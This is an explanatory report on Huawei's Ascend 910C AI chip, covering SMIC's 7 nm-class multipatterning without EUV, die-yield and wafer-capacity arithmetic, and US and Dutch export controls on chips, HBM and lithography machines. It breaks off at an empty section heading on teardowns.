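# Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's EUV lithography prototypes and US export controls

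## How AI chips are made and what the export controls restrict

The Ascend 910C is a chip for training and running artificial-intelligence (AI) models. It was the most capable AI chip designed by Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, as of 2025. Its main rivals come from Nvidia, the American market leader. For some years the United States has tried to stop China from making such chips, or at least from making good ones in quantity. It restricts China's access to the machines that print circuits, the memory that sits beside the processor, and the services of foreign chip factories. China's own versions of these are not yet good enough or plentiful enough. The scarcest circuit-printing machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and China is trying to build its own.

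A rule about "semiconductor manufacturing equipment" is hard to understand without knowing which production step uses the equipment and who else could supply it.

### From design to package

Engineers first design a chip, using specialised software to plan its billions of transistors. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to Taiwan's TSMC, a foundry, or company that manufactures chips for others. Huawei's main foundry is SMIC, the largest in China, though a teardown cited by the research group Epoch AI found TSMC silicon inside the 910C.

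The foundry begins with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, and builds transistors and wiring on it in layers. It prints each layer's pattern with light, a process called lithography. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a lithography machine as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, and optics shrink the image and project it onto the wafer's light-sensitive surface. The wafer then shifts, and the machine prints the next copy. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* shrinks the mask's image fourfold, covers up to 26 by 33 mm in one exposure and processes 295 wafers an hour. Between exposures, other machines etch the pattern into the material and lay down the next film.

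That 26 by 33 mm rectangle has an area of 858 mm², which is why Epoch AI puts the largest possible single die (one piece of silicon cut from the finished wafer) at about 850 mm². The 910C contains two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, of about 665 mm² each. A wafer has the area of 106 such dies, but its round edge cuts off many of them, and defects ruin more. Defects occur at about the same density all over the wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and the yield (the share of dies that work) drops exponentially as die area grows. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei gave the 910C's successor, the Ascend 950, two dies of about 400 mm².

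A logic die has little room to store the data it works on, so AI chips also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked dies of ordinary memory (DRAM). The stacks sit right beside the logic die so that thousands of short copper wires can connect them to it. These wires run through an interposer, usually a slab of silicon, that lies beneath both. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and the American firm Micron make HBM for Nvidia. The teardown of the 910C found Korean HBM too. The Chinese company most likely to replace it is CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer. According to Epoch AI, CXMT was still making too little HBM at the start of 2026 to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips.

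Packaging joins the logic dies, memory and interposer into the product customers buy, called the package or unit. Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, and TSMC assembles it using its CoWoS process. Packaging is difficult, and a single failure can waste every good die and memory stack inside. The loss grows as designers put more silicon into each package.

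| Step | For Nvidia | For Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Lithography machines | ASML, both EUV and older types | ASML, older types only |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC; TSMC for many of the 910C's dies |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stocks from Samsung and SK Hynix; CXMT as its output grows |
| Packaging | TSMC | Separate packaging partners |

### How small a machine can print

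One formula from optics, the Rayleigh criterion, governs the size of the pattern that a lithography machine can print:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 combines everything else about the process, and ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25. To print finer patterns, a chipmaker can shorten the wavelength, widen the aperture, or lower k1 towards that limit. Only shortening the wavelength requires a new kind of light source, and with it new optics and materials.

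The most advanced machines in Chinese foundries use immersion DUV lithography, which sends deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a layer of water above the wafer. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but water raises it to 1.35. Dividing 193 nm by 1.35 gives 143 nm, and multiplying that by 0.25, the lowest possible value of k1, gives a resolution limit of just under 36 nm. ASML rates the machine at 38 nm, so its resolution has almost no room to improve.

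EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the standard machine in ASML's *EUV lithography systems* has an aperture of 0.33. The same formula gives a lower limit of about 10 nm, while ASML rates the machine at 13 nm. The last column below is worked backwards from ASML's rated figures using the formula.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Floor at k1 = 0.25 | Rated resolution | Implied k1 |
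|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

EUV's wavelength is a fourteenth of DUV's, but its smallest printed feature is only about a third the size, mostly because the standard EUV machine's aperture is a quarter as large. EUV reaches 13 nm with k1 comfortably above its lower limit, while immersion DUV is nearly at that limit at 38 nm. To print anything finer than 38 nm, a foundry that has only immersion DUV must build one dense layer from several printing and etching steps, a technique called multipatterning. Chipmakers with EUV use it for the most intricate layers and print the rest with DUV, so a ban on DUV machines would hurt them too.

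The "7 nm" and "5 nm" in chip advertising are names of process nodes, or manufacturing generations, and don't correspond to any of these figures. A smaller number means denser transistors, but it is not a measured length. Foundries sell 3 nm chips, although no machine in the table resolves 3 nm. Transistor density is a better way to compare processes. Epoch AI gives about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for N3P, the TSMC process that Nvidia's Rubin chips use, and 113 million for N+3, SMIC's leading process in mass production. Node names are also used loosely, and Epoch AI itself calls N+3 a 7 nm node in one place and a 5–7 nm equivalent in another.

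### Who writes the American rules, and for what purpose

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. It can require a licence to send a type of item to particular countries. It can also put a company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell to that company. Through its foreign direct product rules, BIS also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, such as Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so these rules can cover many chips made outside the United States.

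In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS said the purpose of its first big set of controls, from October 2022, was "limiting the [People's Republic of China's] ability to engage in activities" that could seriously endanger American security and foreign policy. The activities it listed were military modernisation, mass surveillance, and the design and testing of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

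This is a military rationale for rules that fall mostly on commercial companies. BIS connects the two through what Beijing calls Military-Civil Fusion, a national strategy that, as BIS describes it, removes the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces. If that description is accepted, there is little reason to exempt a civilian AI firm or a civilian chip. BIS argues that chipmaking tools should be restricted too, because domestic production is another way for China to obtain the same chips. BIS also wants to restrict advanced production "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains", and it concedes that rules tuned so finely are more complex than broad ones. That complexity accounts for much of the rules' text in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette.

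### The controls in order, 2018 to 2024

The export controls first targeted EUV machines. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), the United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep ASML from selling them to China. ASML told Reuters that no customer in China has ever bought one. The restriction affects the printing of a chip's finest layers.

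In 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, which barred American companies from dealing with it without a licence. This restricted Huawei's access to American parts and to the leading chip design programs, which are American. A foundry in Taiwan could still make Huawei's chips until 2020, when the United States introduced a foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei and TSMC stopped openly supplying the company.

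The October 2022 rules widened the controls from one company to China as a whole. According to BIS, they added three categories to the control list: high-performance chips, computers that contain them, and the equipment essential for making "advanced-node" chips. For logic chips, "advanced-node" means the 16/14 nm generation and anything denser. Two new foreign direct product rules extended the chip controls to foundries outside the United States, so a Chinese designer could no longer avoid them by ordering a powerful AI chip from abroad. The rules also restricted what American citizens and companies may do to support advanced chip production in China, which affects fabrication by limiting the work of people who install and maintain the equipment.

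The Netherlands then restricted DUV machines, requiring export licences from September 2023 for ASML's more advanced immersion models, the NXT:2000i and later, which include the 38 nm machine described above. A year later it also brought two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, under Dutch licensing. These limits affect SMIC's lithography, for which it has no EUV machines to use instead.

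In October 2023 BIS issued two more rules on the same day. One added equipment to the list, and the other changed the technical thresholds for AI chips and was meant to prevent workarounds. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes two changes that matter for production. Foundries received a set of warning signs to help them spot restricted designs from countries of concern. The licence requirement for controlled chips also began to depend on where the customer was headquartered, so it now covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries.

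### The December 2024 rules

The export controls did not cover HBM as a separate product until the rules of 2 December 2024. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), those rules also covered 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software tool, and added 140 names to the Entity List.

BIS restricts memory by bandwidth density, which is the data rate of a stack divided by its area. Anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needs a licence. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit, and exporters had until 31 December to comply. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth because a buyer could otherwise stay under the limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. The official reason for the control is that Chinese AI chips depend on imported HBM,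 and restricting it is meant to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". Slowing those attempts, rather than stopping them, is a more modest standard for judging the policy than much of the political talk around it sets.

The HBM control applies to memory shipped on its own, so it blocks the supply of memory to a packaging line. Once a manufacturer packages the memory with a logic die whose main job is processing, the product falls under the rules for chips, which set different thresholds.

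Huawei could buy HBM or have CXMT make it. The December rules also addressed the second option by changing the definition of advanced DRAM. The old definition covered DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, a measure of how closely the lines on the chip are spaced. A memory maker could avoid that limit by designing more compact cells or by stacking dies, as HBM does to increase its capacity. The new definition covers DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS described the change as a guard against future workarounds. The definition determines which memory factories in China face the restrictions on equipment.

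Two further provisions concern the machines themselves:

- BIS tightened the licence requirement for parts and other controlled items that go to Chinese companies developing or producing chipmaking equipment. This one sits a step behind the factory. It is meant to keep China from building the tools it cannot import.
- If a building that makes older chips physically connects to one that makes advanced chips, so that production can run across both, exporters must treat the two as a single advanced facility unless they can show otherwise. Without this, a foundry could order machines for the first building and carry the wafers next door.

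BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules for equipment, one covering shipments to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, the other covering deliveries involving 16 listed entities. A foreign-made machine can fall under these rules if it contains even one chip from a factory that uses American tools, and BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip comes from such a factory. Modern lithography machines contain many chips. But both rules largely exempt exporters in a list of allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, because those governments have the authority to impose their own controls. ASML's sales from the Netherlands therefore remained mainly subject to Dutch licensing.

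### Foundries, packagers and a stalled rule, 2025 and 2026

A foundry knows a chip's design and the customer's name, but it cannot easily tell who will end up with the chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on 16 January 2025, therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can overcome the presumption. The rule is aimed at customers who order on someone else's behalf. In a notice of April 2026, BIS (2026) described three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on whether BIS has approved the designer, whether it has approved the packaging company, or whether the designer meets set criteria for authorisation.

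In May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned that merely using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaking US export law. The warning affected only the market for the chips, not their production. In September, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have made it much harder for those firms to buy equipment through subsidiaries. BIS suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

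In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register (2026) changed how BIS reviews licences to sell some finished chips to China, which is a separate matter from what China can make. BIS tightened the foundry rules again with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Most of that rule deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power in data centres abroad, but one part reduces the number of ways to overcome the foundry presumption. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) that the ways still available depend on where the chip's designer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. The firm says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022, and the suspended ownership rule is an example.

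The largest proposed change is the MATCH Act, a bill that Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced in April 2026. Congress had not voted on it by 9 December. The bill would press allies to adopt US restrictions on chipmaking equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), it targets immersion DUV machines and support for equipment that ASML has already delivered, and gives allied governments 150 days to comply. The limits on support may matter more than the limits on sales, because a foundry that stockpiles machines before a ban still needs engineers to keep them running.

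The Dutch government opposes the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised", and ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to lobby against it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The research firm Morningstar estimated €5–7 billion, and added that demand is strong enough for ASML to sell most of the affected machines elsewhere.

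## Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV at SMIC

SMIC makes Huawei's most advanced chips on the immersion DUV machines that the MATCH Act would restrict. In a single exposure, these machines can print repeating lines as narrow as 38 nm, with 38 nm gaps between them. That gives a minimum pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, of 76 nm. The finest wires in SMIC's leading process have a pitch of 32.5 nm. To make them, SMIC uses the lithography machine only to print a coarse starting pattern, then produces the finer pattern by depositing and etching thin films.

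### Turning one printed line into four

One way past the limit is to print every other line, etch those into the wafer, and then print the missing lines in between. The trouble is the second exposure. If it lands 3 nm too far to the left, every gap on that side shrinks by 3 nm and every gap on the other side grows by 3 nm. Abercrombie (2015), in *Self-Aligned Double Patterning, Part One*, describes a method that avoids this, because the extra lines form along the edges of lines that are already there:

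1. The foundry prints and etches a row of widely spaced lines, called mandrels, in a temporary material.
2. A deposition machine coats the whole surface with a thin, even film, which covers the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them.
3. An etch aimed straight down strips the film from the horizontal surfaces. A thin wall, called a spacer, remains on each side of every mandrel.
4. A second etch removes the mandrels and leaves the spacers standing.

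Each mandrel has two sides, so the wafer now carries twice as many lines as the machine printed. The thickness of the film sets the width of these lines, and deposition tools control that thickness very precisely.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning uses the spacers as new mandrels and repeats steps 2 to 4. In *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS* (2019), a study of how to measure such patterns, this reduced the pitch of the lines from 128 nm to 32 nm. SMIC seems to use the same process. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026), Ahmad and Wagner examined slices of a Huawei phone chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They concluded that its fins, the upright slivers of silicon that form the transistors, also start from mandrels at a pitch of 128 nm and end up at a pitch of 32 nm.

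If the initial immersion DUV exposure is as tight as possible, double patterning reaches a pitch of 38 nm and quadruple patterning reaches 19 nm. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026) gives a practical limit of 20 nm for quadruple patterning, compared with 26 nm for a single exposure on a standard EUV machine. Immersion DUV with quadruple patterning can therefore draw finer parallel lines than a single EUV exposure on a standard machine.

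Circuits need more than parallel lines, though. A spacer runs all the way round its mandrel, but a wire has to end at a specific point, so the foundry needs at least one more exposure, with a mask that blocks or cuts the unwanted parts. Abercrombie also notes that the masks no longer resemble the circuit the designer drew. In the version he describes, the spacers mark the gaps between copper wires instead of the wires themselves, and the designer has to add shapes that aren't in the circuit so that a spacer forms where the next wire needs one.

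### Time, alignment and yield

Sophie Thibaut of the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron presented a quadruple-patterning sequence that takes nine operations to make one set of lines, before any cuts. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, lists them as one immersion exposure, two film depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches. Only the exposure uses the lithography machine, so a foundry without EUV needs many more etching and deposition tools as well as more scanner time. For a whole chip at 7 nm, Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives up to 34 patterning steps without EUV and nine with it. The extra steps keep each wafer in the factory longer, and a given set of machines finishes fewer wafers.

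Self-alignment also doesn't correct errors in the width of the mandrels. To make 16 nm lines with 16 nm gaps, a foundry can print mandrels 48 nm wide at a pitch of 128 nm and apply a 16 nm film twice. If the mandrels come out 50 nm wide, the final gaps repeat in the order 16, 18, 16 and 14 nm. The 2 nm error produces a 4 nm difference between gaps that should be identical, an effect engineers call pitch walk. Ahmad and Wagner measured widths alternating between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm in SMIC's finest wires, which they take as a sign of quadruple patterning.

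The cutting mask brings back the sensitivity to misalignment that spacers were supposed to remove. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) shows that any shift in the mask changes a wire's width where the mask, rather than a spacer, sets the wire's edge. Designers can avoid most such edges, but only by accepting stricter rules about what can be placed side by side.

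Each additional patterning step can ruin more dies. If every step spoiled 1% of dies (a made-up rate), 91% would survive nine steps and 71% would survive 34. Servicing restrictions make these losses harder to reduce. Multipatterning depends on alignment accuracy and throughput, but according to Tom's Hardware, the restrictions forbid ASML to improve the alignment accuracy of machines already in China, or to raise their throughput by more than 1%.

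These problems do not by themselves make quadruple patterning uneconomic. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* rates its relative cost as medium and that of standard EUV as high. That is plausible for one layer of straight lines, since Tom's Hardware puts the price of a current EUV machine at roughly $180 million. The cost disadvantage of quadruple patterning grows as more layers need it, and each new SMIC process has needed it for more layers or is likely to.

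### From N+2 to N+4

SMIC has published no roadmap that names its advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them by dissecting the chips in Huawei phones. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping chips made with its first 7 nm-class process, N+1. Its successor, N+2, appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S phone processor. N+2 is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) established from a December 2025 teardown that the Kirin 9030 uses the next process, N+3.

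Designers build a chip's logic from small blocks called standard cells. A cell's height and the distance between neighbouring transistor gates largely determine how many transistors fit in a square millimetre.

| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Finest wire pitch | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | 40 nm | about 93 | Density scaled from N+3 by cell size |
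| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 32.5 nm | 113 | Teardown of a Kirin 9030 |
| SMIC N+4 | 198 nm | 54 nm | – | 138 | Projection by Ahmad and Wagner |
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm | about 40 nm | 108 | Teardown of a MediaTek phone chip |
| TSMC N3P | – | – | – | 224 | Epoch AI |

In N+3, SMIC set the pitches of several layers close to the limit of each immersion DUV patterning technique, and moved to the next technique only where it had to. Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 80–82 nm in the fourth to sixth wiring layers, just large enough for a single exposure. The first and second wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are just large enough for double patterning. Only the fins and the very lowest wires, at about 32 nm, need quadruple patterning.

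With these methods, N+3 is about 5% denser than TSMC's N6, although TSMC has EUV machines available for N6. Some of the density comes from SMIC placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which makes the cell shorter. N6 puts the contact off to one side. TechInsights finds N+3 significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and TSMC's N3P is twice as dense as N+3 according to Epoch AI's figures.

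Density is also a poor guide to speed or power use. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power phone core delivers 20% more integer performance than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design and the rest from the older process. Power use also limits AI chips, because a data centre can supply only so much power and remove only so much heat.

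N+4 is still a projection. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC would shrink the cell by running four of the lowest wires through it instead of five. The pitch of the second wiring layer would then have to shrink from 40 to about 35 nm, and that of the first from 38 to 36 nm if SMIC keeps its present ratio of wires to gates. Both would fall below the 38 nm limit of double patterning and need quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own but expect the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3 and to increase density by about 20%. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay on N+3 for the Ascend 950 and 960 and move to N+4 with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Ahmad and Wagner also sketch an N+5 with about 164 million transistors per square millimetre, which would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

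### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

Two formulas turn wafers into working dies. The first is a standard approximation for the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer of diameter d, when each has area A:

gross dies = π × (d/2)² / A − π × d / √(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer, this gives 106 − 26, or about 80 gross dies, for the 665 mm² logic die of the Ascend 910C, and 177 − 33, or about 143, for the 400 mm² die of the Ascend 950.

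The other formula gives the share of dies without a defect. If defects fall at random with an average density D, then

yield = e^(−A × D)

SMIC doesn't publish D, but a yield for one chip implies it. Epoch AI works through a case in which the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip, yields 70%. Solving e^(−1.37 × D) = 0.7 gives about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same density produces very different results for larger dies:

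| | Phone chip, 137 mm² | Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | Ascend 910C die, 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross dies per wafer | 459 | 143 | 80 |
| Yield | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| Good dies per wafer | 321 | 50 | 14 |
| Working silicon per wafer | 44,000 mm² | 20,200 mm² | 9,500 mm² |

With two logic dies per package, a wafer supplies enough working dies for 25 packages of the 950 or seven of the 910C. Part of that advantage comes from the 950 containing 40% less logic silicon, but a wafer of the smaller dies still yields 2.1 times as much working silicon. Epoch AI bases its view that Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield on this arithmetic. Large dies were practical for Huawei while TSMC supplied many of them, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The smaller dies also make Huawei rely more on packaging. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes advanced packaging as a way for Huawei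 to offset the limits of SMIC's processes.

The 70% yield for the phone chip is Epoch AI's assumption, and the estimates for large dies are very sensitive to it. If the phone chip yielded 85%, the same method would give 37 good 910C dies per wafer; at 50% it would give fewer than three. Real defects also tend to cluster, so large dies do somewhat better than the formula predicts. The Kirin 9020 uses N+2, while the 950 uses N+3, a newer process with more quadruple patterning and quite possibly more defects. 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, as expecting significant yield challenges on N+3. Even so, a wafer of the smaller 950 dies would hold more working silicon than a wafer of 910C dies unless N+3's defect density reached about 0.45 per square centimetre, over 70% higher than N+2's.

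A manufacturer can still sell some dies that have defects, because much of an AI chip consists of identical cores and a faulty one can be switched off. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, 18% of 665 mm² dies have no defect and another 31% have exactly one. Suppose these cores occupy 60% of the die and Huawei can sell a die with one of them switched off. Usable yield then doubles from 18% to 36%, or about 29 dies per wafer. Under the same assumptions, the yield of a 400 mm² die rises from 35% to 57%. Switching off cores therefore helps the larger die proportionally more, but the smaller die still has the higher yield.

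There is little evidence about actual Ascend yields. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) call the yields of SMIC's 7 nm-class processes poor and blame immature processes, export controls and the large Ascend die. Their forecasts assume yields below those of TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and they consider their assumptions conservative.

### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's own factories

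The usual measure of a chip factory's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of new wafers it begins processing. For SMIC's processes at 7 nm and below, Patel and colleagues estimated 45,000 wafer starts per month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC doesn't confirm such figures, and other estimates are much lower.

In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported, citing unnamed sources, that all of China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips. The goal was 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), and some sources mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. Nikkei's production figure is less than half of SemiAnalysis's capacity figure, even though it covers the whole country. Idle machines are unlikely to explain the difference. TrendForce's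 *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC as a whole was running at 93.7% of capacity in the summer of 2026, though that average includes its many older lines.

A note from the bank UBS may also support a low number, depending on what its figures measure. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* interprets the note as putting Chinese capacity at 22/28 nm and below at 30,000–50,000 wafers a month in 2025. That figure includes several older processes, so capacity at 7 nm would have to be lower. But the quoted passage describes "capacity expansion" growing from 30,000–50,000 in 2025 to 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026, which may refer to the capacity that factories add each year. If so, the figures don't show how much capacity China already had and can't settle the dispute between Nikkei's sources and SemiAnalysis.

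Nearly everyone expects 7 nm capacity to grow. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, a faster increase than SemiAnalysis assumed. According to TrendForce's (2025) summary, the same report described three factories dedicated to Huawei's AI chips. One was due to start production by the end of 2025 and the other two in 2026. At full capacity, the three together could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and runs these factories. They estimate Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none.

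Equipment purchases don't show that a company is producing chips. Tom's Hardware describes two Huawei-linked companies, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, as still building pilot lines and development capacity. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is further along, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders, so Hua Hong didn't have to develop its process alone. Export controls that name SMIC are less effective when a second foundry has the same process.

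### How many dies 20,000 wafers can give

Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei would need at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month "to produce millions of Ascend die per month". Each wafer has room for 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers would produce at most 1.6 million a month, short of "millions" even at a perfect yield. At the 18% yield calculated above, they would produce about 285,000 good dies a month, and at 36% about 580,000. The smaller dies of the Ascend 950 would raise the maximum to 2.9 million, but reaching two million would still require a yield of 70%.

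The statement makes sense if "month" is a slip for "year". At an 18% yield, 20,000 wafers a month produce 3.4 million good dies a year, enough logic for 1.7 million 910C packages if none are lost in packaging. Another claim in the same article supports this reading. Patel and colleagues say SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies as early as 2026 with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. Nine percent of 60,000 wafers a month is 65,000 wafers a year, so each wafer would need at least 15 good dies, a yield of 19%. If capacity is 45,000 wafers a month, the required yield is 26%. Both yields are close to what Epoch AI's assumption implies. Making a million dies a month with that share of capacity would require more dies than the wafers can hold.

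They also say that SMIC could make "tens of millions" of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. The total depends heavily on the yield. At a yield of 18%, 45,000 wafers a month would give 7.7 million good dies a year, and 80,000 would give 13.7 million. To reach 20 million, SMIC would need a yield of 46% at the lower capacity or 26% at the higher one.

SMIC won't devote all its advanced wafers to Ascend, because other customers want them. A wafer that yields 14 dies for the 910C could yield 321 phone chips, and Patel and colleagues say this is why SMIC gave Ascend a relatively small share of its capacity in 2025. They still expected SMIC to have enough capacity for Huawei by the end of that year, after which memory would limit Ascend output. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a July article for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES,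 Liang and Li (2026) instead describe SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than Chinese design skill. The two accounts are compatible if Huawei gets the wafers it needs and its competitors don't. That is harder to believe if Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 wafers is right, because at an 18% yield even Huawei would need most of the country's advanced wafers to make 1.5 million 910Cs a year.

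## The Ascend 910C and where its parts came from

Huawei had two sources of logic dies for the Ascend 910C, SMIC and TSMC. When it began shipping the chip in volume in 2025, it already held a large stock of TSMC dies, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying it since 2020. A Chinese chip designer had ordered the dies in its own name. These orders prompted the foundry rules of January 2025. The TSMC dies also complicate the usual description of the 910C as a Chinese-made chip.

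### Two 910B dies in one package

The 910C descends from the Ascend 910 of 2019, which had one compute die and four stacks of HBM. TSMC made that die until September 2020 on a 7 nm-class process with some EUV layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The next version, the 910B, has a different die with fewer than the original's 32 cores. The 910C combines two 910B dies in one package.

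*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper that Huawei co-wrote, describes the chip in detail under the name "Ascend 910". The chip's two identical dies share eight memory stacks and exchange data over a fast link inside the package. Each die has 24 cores for multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in running an AI model, and 48 for simpler operations on one element at a time. Each die also has seven transceivers that link it to the other chips in the CloudMatrix384, a system of 384 Ascend chips spread over 16 racks.

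| Property | Ascend 910C | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Two, about 665 mm² each | Epoch AI |
| Cores | 48 matrix, 96 vector | Huawei's paper, both dies added |
| Memory | 128 GB in eight stacks | Epoch AI; Huawei's paper |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 terabytes per second | Twice Epoch AI's figure for the Ascend 950PR |
| Peak speed, 8-bit integers | About 1,500 trillion operations per second | Calculated from Huawei's paper |
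| Peak speed, 16-bit numbers | About 750 trillion operations per second | Assumed to be half the 8-bit speed |

The paper's test results imply a peak 8-bit speed of about 1,500 trillion operations per second. One chip reads 6,688 tokens (short pieces of text) of a prompt per second, which the paper reports as 4.45 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of peak speed. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1,503 trillion. For generating text, dividing 1,943 by 1.29 gives 1,506 trillion. The chip has no dedicated hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the team converted DeepSeek-R1, the model it was testing, to 8-bit integers. On 16 benchmarks, the converted model was about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service.

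The 910C's 128 GB of memory is divided among eight stacks, or 16 GB per stack. That capacity is consistent with eight-die stacks of HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. Epoch AI believes most of the Samsung memory Huawei stockpiled was of this kind.

The paper calls the chip Huawei's "2024-era flagship", but in March 2025 TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China’s AI Race Heats Up* (2025) described production as under way ahead of a launch. By October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that mass shipments had begun earlier that year.

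### What the teardowns found

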